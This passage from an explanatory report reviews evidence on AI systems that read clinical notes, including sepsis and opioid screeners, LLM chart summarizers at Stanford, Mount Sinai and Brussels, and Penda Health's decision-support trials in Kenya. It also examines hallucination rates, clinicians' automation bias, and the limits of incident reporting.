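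The abstract also reports 2,539 alerts in the first twenty months and 1,978 in the next eight, so the monthly average rose from about 127 to about 247. The silent-mode results had implied that alerts should fall by more than half. At the observed monthly averages, clinicians would have selected "no infection suspected" about 32 to 38 times a month before the change and 44 to 54 times after it, so although they accepted a larger share of the alerts, they probably also dismissed more of them. The abstract does not explain the increase. The departments may have been busier, or the hospital may have counted alerts differently. The lower threshold (COMPOSER alone had used 0.6) may also have added alerts that the notes did not filter out.

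This was a before-and-after study with no control group. Its main weakness is that any other change between the two periods can look like an effect of the software. The San Diego researchers used the earlier data to forecast how often clinicians would have selected "no infection suspected" without the language model, taking account of the season, the number of patients and how ill they were. But no forecast can separate the software's effect from that of something else that happened at the same time. For instance, if staff heard in August 2024 that the alerts now took their notes into account, they might have become less willing to reject the alerts.

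A hospital could avoid this problem by randomly assigning patients to the old or new version. Even then, clinicians' replies would be a poor measure of the alerts' value, as the trial of the kidney alert showed.

Patients' health would be a better measure. An earlier before-and-after study in the same hospitals found that hospital deaths from sepsis fell by a relative 17% after the hospitals introduced the original COMPOSER, which does not read notes. The 2026 abstract does not report deaths, so it can't show whether reading the notes adds to that benefit.

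### A screen for opioid misuse

Clinical notes can reveal conditions, such as opioid misuse, that are missing from a patient's diagnosis codes. *Artificial Intelligence for Opioid Safety Surveillance from Clinical Text*, a review of 47 studies, suggests that diagnosis codes alone underestimate opioid-related harm. It also reports that most of the studies used past records and that there is little evidence of benefit to patients.

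One of the few systems in live use is at the University of Wisconsin's hospital. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) describes software that screens hospitalized adults for possible opioid misuse, so that a doctor can call in an addiction specialist. *Nature Medicine* published the preprint in 2025 as *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder*.

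The software, which is not a language model, converts the notes into a list of coded medical concepts and passes them to a neural network. The researchers had trained the network on more than 35,000 hospital stays in which patients completed a standard questionnaire about drug use. The software updates the patient's score with each new note. If the estimated probability exceeds 5%, an alert recommends a consultation whenever a clinician opens the chart.

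The study compared March to October 2023, when the software was running, with the same months of 2021 and 2022. Addiction specialists saw 1.35% of adult patients before the software was introduced and 1.51% after. This met the study's goal of showing that the new arrangement was no worse than the old one. But doctors could still refer patients themselves with the software running, so the study compared doctors alone with doctors who had the software, and did not test the software alone.

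The alert itself led directly to only 34 of the consultations. It appeared 4,328 times during 157 hospital stays, with a median of ten times per stay, so about one alert in 127 led to a consultation. Clinicians dismissed about 90% of the alerts without giving a reason. Before the hospital-wide launch, all six clinicians who answered a survey said that the alert was helpful and did not disrupt their work.

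The fall in readmissions attracted the most attention. Among patients who saw an addiction specialist, 13.7% returned to hospital within 30 days in the earlier periods and 7.9% in the later one, a difference of about 16 readmissions. The researchers estimate that the software cost $6,801 per readmission prevented.

The software is unlikely to have caused all of that fall. At the earlier rate, about five of the 34 patients referred through the alert would have returned to hospital, so even if none did, that would explain only five of the 16. The alert may also have prompted doctors to order consultations in other ways, as happened with the kidney alert. But the patients who saw a specialist in 2023 may also have differed from those in earlier years. The readmission rate among all adult patients did not change.

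The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* describes the result as 47% lower odds of readmission for patients the AI identified than for patients whom clinicians referred. In the preprint, the 47% comes from comparing everyone who saw a specialist after the software was introduced with everyone who saw one before. Most patients in the later group saw a specialist without an order placed through the alert.

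### Shaked, an emergency system in Israel

Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, uses a system called Shaked in its emergency departments. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes it as a combination of several language models. Shaked suggests diagnoses and treatments, and warns doctors about patients who may deteriorate.

Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports the developers' claim that in six months the system, Shaked, shortened the time needed to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. AFORAM's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), published by the hospital's American supporters, describes three cases. In one, a young woman had symptoms that strongly suggested a stroke. Shaked drew the doctors' attention to a dental procedure two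 weeks earlier, and a specialist then diagnosed inflamed gums. These cases show that the system can help, but they leave out those in which its suggestions were wrong or doctors had already thought of them.

The study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, a few weeks after these claims, is more cautious. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* found that the hospital could integrate Shaked safely, but that clinicians used it less and less over the four-week pilot. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that they seldom learned anything new from the suggestions. Because the study was an early-stage evaluation, meant to find safety and usability problems before larger tests, it is weak evidence for or against the claimed time savings. The hospital may also have improved the system since the pilot.

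It is also unclear how much Shaked relies on notes. Syfrah (2025) reproduces a trial registry entry for a language-model system at Rambam, under the same lead researcher, that analyzes structured patient data. AFORAM says that Shaked uses medical histories, laboratory results and symptoms, which could come from fields, notes or both. According to the registry entry, the researchers also plan to examine how well the system handles documentation in Hebrew and English, which would matter more if it reads prose. Until the developers clarify this, Shaked's results are weak evidence about the value of notes.

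The registered study may provide better evidence on whether the system saves time. It aims to include 20,000 patients and compare how long they stay in the emergency department when doctors do and don't see the recommendations. But it is observational, so the researchers do not randomly assign patients to the two groups. If doctors consult the system mainly for complicated patients, who stay longer anyway, the study could fail to show a benefit even if the system shortens stays.

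### ChatEHR and claim-by-claim checking

Other systems answer clinicians' questions instead of sending alerts, and the clinician decides what to do with the answer. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford's hospitals built into their record system. A clinician opens a patient's chart, chooses a period and the types of data to include, and types a question. If the record is too long for the model, the software splits it up, processes the parts at the same time and combines the results. It can handle records of up to 20 million tokens, so the model can read every note without a retrieval step that might leave one out. A clinician who chooses too short a period can still exclude a relevant note.

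Summaries are the most common request. To estimate how many errors they contain, the researchers adapted a method called VeriFact, which compares each part of a summary with the patient's record:

1. Software cuts the summary and the record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters.
2. For each piece of the summary, it selects up to 200 pieces of the record with the most similar meaning, using embeddings.
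3. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judges whether those pieces support every relevant fact in the piece of the summary. A fact that follows only from general medical knowledge counts as unsupported.
4. The model then sorts the unsupported facts. A hallucination has no basis in the record, such as an operation that it never mentions. An inaccuracy contradicts the record, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5.

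The researchers applied this to 719 summaries from September to December 2025. The summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each, and half had no more than one unsupported claim. These rates had hardly improved since a test the previous July, before the hospital-wide launch, when they were 0.74 and 1.75.

When the researchers read examples from the July test, they found that most errors concerned the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, or who had done what. Some summaries also misstated the overall plan, for example by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. These errors matter for decision support because a summary that reverses two events could make a drug that a patient stopped because of a reaction look like one they later tolerated.

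The method can check thousands of summaries, which no team of doctors could do by hand, but it can count a true statement as a hallucination if the search in step 2 misses the supporting passage. It also treats the record as correct, so it would accept an outdated statement such as the invented patient's old line about aching thighs. It does not look for omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark.

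Other parts of ChatEHR work more like conventional decision support. Stanford has built seven "automations", each of which runs a fixed instruction on many records. One looks for patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions they rated, but the hospital referred only 20% of the patients they confirmed as suitable, perhaps because patients or their families preferred other care.

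Drafting documents from the record also gave mixed results. Two thirds of the pre-visit summaries were usable in a small pilot for an ear, nose and throat clinic, but only one in eight end-of-shift summaries for nurses was usable in another pilot. The researchers concluded that clinical staff need to work closely with developers on the instructions for each task.

### Epic's summaries at Mount Sinai

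Many hospitals will buy such a tool instead of building one. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated a summary tool from Epic, a large maker of record systems, across Mount Sinai's seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results of their preprint. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and on average drew on only 5.8% of the available notes.

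That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because about half of the text in Pennsylvania's notes was duplicated and a summary of a current hospital stay may not need a note from years ago. But the tool cannot include a fact that appears only in notes it did not use. A low share is therefore a reason to check for omissions, especially of old facts that still matter, such as a drug reaction.

The researchers also built a detector that splits each summary into single statements and checks them. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five others, where it agreed with physicians on 97% of the 295 statements. They then ran it on the remaining 671 summaries, and it flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 statements as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

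Five summaries are a small basis for trusting a detector. Agreement of 97% with physicians is also limited evidence of accuracy, because if 12% of statements were wrong, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with physicians 88% of the time. The estimate of how many of its flags are correct depends on perhaps 35 statements in the validation set. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of all statements, the true share of wrong statements would be about 9%, and if it missed 3%, the share would be about 15%. Either would be high for a document that doctors might rely on.

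Epic's seven flagged statements per summary are not directly comparable with ChatEHR's 2.33. The two teams divided summaries differently, used different detectors and may have applied different standards of support. Only testing both tools on the same patients with the same check could show which makes fewer errors.

Epic's tool was also inconsistent. When it summarized the same patient twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Some of the differences may be harmless, since two good summaries can include different details. But two doctors who read different summaries of one patient may start with different facts.

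In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little checking. Their caution is sensible if roughly one in eight statements lacks support.

### An assistant in Brussels

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant built by the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The assistant runs entirely on the hospital's own computers, partly to protect patients' privacy. The software sends each question to the model, Qwen3-235B, with the patient's coded allergies, chronic conditions, drugs and vaccinations. Each entry includes the date it was recorded, so that the model can treat old information with caution. The software then adds up to 20 of the hospital's documents, also dated, stopping at 50,000 characters.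 It can also add the ten most recent letters and reports from other institutions.

Supplying dates is a simple defense against outdated notes, although the researchers did not test how well it works. The length limit is a bigger concern, because 50,000 characters is roughly 8,000 words, far less than the complete record of a patient with a long illness. During a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, one complained that the assistant had no access to a patient's cancer history. Another noticed that pathology reports were missing, because the hospital had not indexed them correctly.

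In another case from the pilot, the assistant stated that doctors were considering palliative care for a patient, although nothing in the record mentioned this. The physician reported the statement as a hallucination, but added that it was true and that nobody had written it down yet. A claim-by-claim check would rightly count it as a hallucination, because the model had no evidence for it and the same guess could have been wrong for another patient with the same notes.

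In another case, the assistant suggested that tuberculosis might be causing a patient's low oxygen level. The doctors had not considered this and decided to test for it. The assistant also retrieved the right data for a score that estimates bleeding risk but misinterpreted some of the score's components. For example, it did not recognize that one of them refers to active bleeding.

### How much clinicians use these assistants

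The hospital in Brussels opened the assistant to all physicians, nurses and students after the pilot. Between May 8 and October 13, 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it, and just over half used it at least once a week. Searches for specific information made up 36.8% of conversations, summaries 26.5% and help with writing notes 20.7%. Only 11.0% were for clinical decision support. In the pilot, a quarter of conversations were about possible diagnoses.

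At Stanford, about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians gained access to ChatEHR in September 2025. In the first three months, 1,075 completed the training, and users opened about 23,000 sessions. Roughly 100 people used it on a typical day. These figures show that a hospital can make such tools fast and convenient enough for some clinicians to keep using them, but not that the answers were right or that patients benefited, since people also return to convenient but unreliable tools.

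User feedback is of little help in judging accuracy. In the Brussels pilot, physicians rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), and 22 of the ratings were negative. After launch, users rated fewer than 1% of answers. Omissions were the most common specific complaint in the pilot, but a clinician can report an omission only after finding the missing fact elsewhere. Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals cannot depend on users to monitor these systems. They suggest that hospitals review random samples of conversations or use a second model to look for unsafe answers.

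Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR's question-and-answer tool saves time worth about $2.2 million a year. They assume that 100 people each ask three questions a day, that each answer saves ten minutes, and that an hour of a physician's time costs $120. Nobody measured the time saved. If clinicians spent five of the ten minutes checking each answer against the record, the saving would be half as large. If they didn't check, the full saving might be real, but some of the unsupported claims, which average 2.33 per summary, could affect a decision.

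Stanford's training video tells users to verify the model's answers before relying on them. Shah and colleagues expect that users may check less as they get used to the tool, and recommend recording how often they open the source documents. The developers also plan to link each fact in an answer to its exact place in the record, which would make checking faster. Controlled studies, in which researchers know which answers are wrong, could test whether clinicians then notice the errors.

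## Whether clinicians catch the errors

Official guidance on AI scribes relies on clinicians to check what the software writes. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of such documents, identifies this as their clearest point of agreement. Manitoba's medical regulator, for example, requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters the record. The rule protects patients only if clinicians usually recognize wrong statements when they read them. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians advice that the researchers know is wrong.

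### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the suggested next steps.

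Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so scores in those cases probably fell by about 28 points.

All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of doctors in each group used them, according to NEJM Clinician. The training did not prevent the problem, and the trial can't show whether training reduced it because there was no untrained group. There was also no group working without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

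Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real system that is usually right would build trust in the same way.

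Physicians also miss errors in routine paperwork. In a study of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, they missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*).

### When advice helps more than it harms

A doctor who never changed an answer would be safe from wrong advice but would gain nothing from good advice. The net effect of a model on accuracy is roughly:

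change in accuracy = (share of cases where only the model is right × share of these in which the doctor switches) − (share of cases where only the doctor is right × share of these in which the doctor gives way)

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured all four quantities in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their program, CORA, answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own answers.

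Only CORA was right in 171 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians switched to its answer in 110 of these. Only the physician was right in 48, and the physicians switched to CORA's wrong answer in 17 of these. The formula predicts a gain of 12.6 percentage points. The measured gain was 11.8 points, from 70.8% to 82.6%, because physicians lost six more correct answers in other situations.

When the model is less accurate or the doctor more expert, AI advice can lead to more wrong changes than correct ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 assessments in which pathology experts, with AI advice, judged whether the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. The experts changed their own answer to the AI's in 67 assessments, correctly in 29 and wrongly in 38. Time pressure did not make wrong changes more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

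*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found a similar difference between novices and experts when models suggested diagnoses from the text of real admission records. The suggestions helped less experienced doctors but did not improve specialists' performance, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

### Source links, warnings and explanations

The most common safeguard is a link from each statement to its source. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that links make doctors more willing to follow advice of both kinds:

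| Physician's judgment of the sources | Only CORA right: physician switched | Only physician right: physician kept the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| At least one supported it | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Links to sources can still be useful, because CORA was right more often when a source supported its answer (92.9% versus 65.8%). But when a source appeared to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomize which answers had convincing sources. Physicians who already found an answer persuasive may also have judged its sources more generously.

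A clinician who follows a link to the patient's record can discover that the model invented a drug reaction, but not that the note is out of date. A safer display would show conflicting evidence, such as a later prescription for a similar drug, alongside the supporting evidence.

Another safeguard is to show doctors how other models rate the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light color. The rating was the average of scores from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher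 than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped. The ratings may also work less well on errors that models make on their own. Other models can easily spot an error that researchers plant in one model's answer, but different models often make the same mistakes, as they did on the radiology questions of Wind and colleagues. The traffic light could then be green for a dangerous answer.

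Explanations have had mixed effects on whether clinicians catch AI errors. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Another study cited in *AI Consilium* found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. By contrast, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment in radiology, found that physicians corrected more of a model's errors when it explained its reasoning. Written reasoning may give a doctor more to check than a picture does, but it only helps if the doctor has the knowledge and time to check it.

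### Editing drafts

In the experiments above, doctors had to choose between their own answer and the model's. When a model drafts a document, the doctor may have no answer of their own to compare it with. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied this at NYU Langone Health in New York, in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*. For each of 100 hospital admissions from December 2023, they had one hospital course written by a physician and one written by a language model. The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay.

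Ten residents edited the model's version and the physicians' version without knowing who had written which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each pair. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions. They rated the model's as more complete, by an average of 3.0 points on a scale where zero meant no difference, but about one point worse for invented statements. Overall scores were similar.

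The senior doctors judged the texts after editing, so the residents had failed to remove the extra inventions. Fluent writing and the short time limit probably explain the missed errors better than trust in a machine, because the residents did not know which texts came from a model. The lead author, William Small, does warn in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review) that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. NYU has since linked every fact in its AI-generated summaries to the original note, and plans a randomized trial of note quality and charting time.

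*For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A language model's mistakes may be harder to notice because they usually read well, whereas speech recognition often produces an obviously wrong word. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected names, drug doses and details of tests. These edits don't show how many errors clinicians missed.

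Editing is least likely to fix omissions. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes an online discussion started by a rehabilitation doctor who had received an AI-generated discharge summary. The summary was well written and listed the drugs the hospital had started, but it did not explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anti-seizure drug, or mention whether the patient had had a seizure. The doctor could already see the drugs in the coded record and needed the reasons for them.

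### Assistants that read the record

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout, an assistant developed at Duke University's health system. Scout searches a patient's notes, coded data and uploaded documents, and shows the passage behind each claim it takes from a note. Twenty physicians, nurses and other staff each completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. They did five with Scout and five with the record system alone, in random order.

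Tasks took an average of 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 minutes without it, a reduction of 37.6%. Participants also reported less mental effort with Scout. The time saved was under four minutes per task, while Stanford's estimate of ChatEHR's value assumes a saving of ten minutes per question, though the tasks differed.

Senior physicians who did not know which tool a participant had used scored the work from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an average loss of less than half a point, and Scout met that standard on all three measures. But a rare dangerous mistake may barely change an average, and 200 cases are too few to measure such mistakes. The researchers also told participants to verify their work and planted no errors, so the trial can't show how many errors a busy doctor would catch.

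Duke also used a second model to look for unsupported claims, adapting the same method that Stanford had. When people checked a subset by hand, they found that the record supported most of the claims the model had flagged. Stanford's automated error counts for ChatEHR may therefore be too high as well.

AI summaries of patient records may not save physicians time. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested such summaries for patients admitted with heart failure. Physicians answered 88.0% of questions about the patients correctly with the summaries and 86.4% without them, and the summaries did not significantly shorten the task overall. Even so, 87.5% of the physicians said the summaries would save them time.

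A larger trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, is listed as in progress, with no results. The registry entry, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, describes 284 outpatient physicians, half of whom receive Epic's summaries for 90 days. The main outcome is how demanding physicians say their work is, and others include time spent in the record, job satisfaction and patients' experience of care. The entry lists no measure of errors, so the results may show whether the summaries make work easier but not whether physicians catch the mistakes in them.

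### Harmful and helpful advice in Kenya

The best evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied the first version of Penda's software, AI Consult, in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. When a clinician pressed a button during a visit, GPT-4o commented on the notes and data entered so far.

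Kenyan physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had requested the fullest form of advice. They compared the notes before the advice, the advice and the final notes. In 115 visits (7.8%), the advice included a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate drug. In 547 visits, the clinician's notes already contained a safety risk before the advice.

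| | Risk in the clinician's notes reduced after advice | Harmful advice reflected in the final notes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 67 visits | 25 visits |
| Partly | 51 visits | 42 visits |
| Total | 118 visits | 67 visits |

The paper's results show that the risk was fully removed in only 67 visits, not in all 118 as its abstract states. Per 1,000 visits, the advice reduced a risk in about 80, and a harmful recommendation reached the final notes in about 46. Counting only full removal and full adoption, the figures are 46 and 17. Helpful changes therefore outnumbered harmful ones by about two to one on the broader count and three to one on the stricter count. The counts aren't weighted by severity, so a corrected cough medicine counts as much as a dangerous dose.

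Agweyu and colleagues are concerned that clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations (67 of 115) but reduced only 22% of the risks in their own notes (118 of 547). In 362 visits, clinicians kept to a risky course even though the model had given helpful guidance. If they had followed helpful advice as often as harmful advice, they would have reduced the risk in about 280 visits instead of 118.

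The 58% probably overstates how easily the model misled clinicians. The researchers re-examined the recommendations rated as major safety concerns and found that many endorsed a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already written down. Those errors would have appeared in the final notes even if the clinician had never pressed the button. Helpful advice, by contrast, usually required the clinician to change a plan. The model still failed patients when it approved their clinicians' mistakes, but it did not introduce those mistakes.

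The study had no control group, and one reviewer judged most of the visits. Clinicians may also have used the button more for difficult patients. Penda's quality team followed up on the harmful recommendations and found no resulting injuries.

### Interrupting only for serious problems

Penda redesigned the software because clinicians used the button in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. The second version checks every visit automatically as the clinician fills in the record. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open, and a red pop-up, meant for serious risks, requires the clinician to acknowledge it. During testing, the designers relaxed the criteria for red because the software was interrupting clinicians over every missing detail in a patient's history.

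*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent physicians rated the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which group the clinician was in. Clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These reductions imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per 100 visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49.

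In the first month, the software alone made no significant difference to diagnostic or treatment errors. Clinicians who had it left red alerts, the model's most serious concerns, unresolved about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, appointed colleagues to promote it and told each clinician how their response to red alerts compared with others'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the software, compared with 40% among those who couldn't see the alerts. Clinicians with the software also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning from it.

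Coaching clinicians to clear red alerts could also teach them to accept incorrect alerts. The physicians found no treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with a red treatment alert. They also found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the final treatment color was green, and a clinician who takes green as approval would miss those errors.

Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care, because the reviewers saw only the notes, and clinicians with the software wrote longer ones. The reviewers also agreed with each other only moderately better than chance. OpenAI funded the study and employed several of its authors. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two Nigerian clinics that did not rely on notes. Physicians there examined the same patients as the health workers and judged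 the health workers' plans from before and after the model's advice, without knowing which was which. The study also used laboratory tests for common conditions.

In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced rule-based reminders for some common conditions, along with other quality measures, and adherence to the relevant guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the rules covered few conditions, so Penda turned to a language model to support the rest of its clinicians' work.

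### Effects on patients

Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in patients' recovery. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the software said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. But only about 40% of patients responded, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size.

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

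Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the software and 2.0% of the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favor of the software, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with no effect. The adjustment reversed the direction, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the software group and 9% of the control group. The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the software, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

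Reviewers again gave better ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians who had the software. Of 1,000 red alerts, they rated 918 as safe and appropriate and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The reviewers considered 716 of these decisions unjustified, and at least 634 of those must have been responses to alerts they had rated safe and appropriate. The clinicians' more frequent mistake in this trial was failing to act fully on good advice. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice are not designed to measure that mistake.

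The software read what the clinician had just entered, not years of older notes, so the trial provides little evidence on whether clinicians would notice an outdated or copied statement. The trial found no sign of serious harm, with 14 hospitalizations or deaths in the software group and 17 in the control group, but these events were too rare to compare reliably. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

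## Incident reports, privacy and legal requirements

Trials of decision support are usually too small to detect rare harms. If a note-reading system caused a serious injury once in 20,000 visits, a trial like Penda's second one, with roughly 4,850 patients in the software group, would have about a one in five chance of including at least one case. A hospital network with a million visits a year would have about 50 cases a year. If staff notice and report one, investigators can work out what went wrong.

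### What incident reports can add

Staff submit incident reports when something goes wrong or nearly does. These reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Researchers who plant errors in notes have to think of them in advance, while a nurse may report that the software summarized a letter about a different patient with the same name.

Voluntary incident reports can't show how often a failure happens. An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of times staff used the software. The reports capture an unknown fraction of the errors and don't show how often staff used the software. If a hospital receives ten reports about one product and two about another, the first may be worse, or staff may use it more or be more willing to report its mistakes.

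Taylor (2026) reports in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that the patient safety nonprofit ECRI opened its reporting network to errors by AI tools in August 2026. The network has collected reports about medical devices since 1972. Clinicians can now report wrong or unsafe AI outputs, including those they caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and publishes warnings about hazards. It says that no central system in health care tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

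ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These percentages are shares of respondents, not of outputs, and they cover every kind of AI tool. The most common tools were scribes (37%), followed by decision support built into the record and chatbots for clinicians (31% each).

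The best-described errors of note-reading tools still come from pilots and studies in which researchers were already collecting the software's answers. One example is the Brussels assistant's unsupported statement about palliative care. A hospital that buys a tool without running a study may have nobody collecting its answers.

Nurses' accounts describe the work of correcting the software, which error counts leave out. For *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) held focus groups with nurses and examined three tools, including a charting application from Epic. The report opens with the shift of a fictional nurse, "Susan", based on the experiences of several real nurses. She tries to make sense of AI-written chart summaries and orders, looks for errors and suggests corrections. Wells and Park conclude that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested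 tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' mistakes. They cite a nurses' union survey that may have attracted nurses who already had complaints. Susan's shift can't be investigated as an incident because it is a composite, but it suggests looking for unreported errors among those that nurses quietly fix.

### Why the record is thin

Incident reports include an error only if someone notices it, suspects the software and takes the time to report it. Many errors go unnoticed, as when a doctor accepts a fluent but false sentence or never sees an alert that the software wrongly suppressed. The large share of unsure respondents in ECRI's survey suggests that even safety managers often can't tell whether an AI tool has made a mistake.

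Some staff stay silent for other reasons. ECRI ranks failure to recognize and report harm fifth among its ten main patient safety concerns for 2026, and the list also includes a culture of blame. Unclear responsibility further discourages reporting, because a nurse who signed an AI-drafted note may be reporting their own mistake. Reporting can also decline as a tool becomes routine, as Griot and colleagues found in Brussels.

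An organization that logs every decision and every correction can calculate how often decisions are changed, which it can't do from voluntary reports. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, is testing AI that screens requests to approve treatment in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians' review. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. This isn't an error rate, since the AI may have referred requests to clinicians that it was never meant to settle alone. A hospital could keep the same kind of log for advice based on notes.

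### Identifying details and sensitive remarks

Such a log contains patients' notes, which are harder to make anonymous than coded data. A hospital can delete the columns for name, address and date of birth from a table of diagnoses, but in a note the identifying details are part of the sentences, as in "her brother, the mayor, drove her in". Software can search for names and dates but will miss some. If it finds 99% of identifying details and a patient has 300 notes with five details each, about 15 remain.

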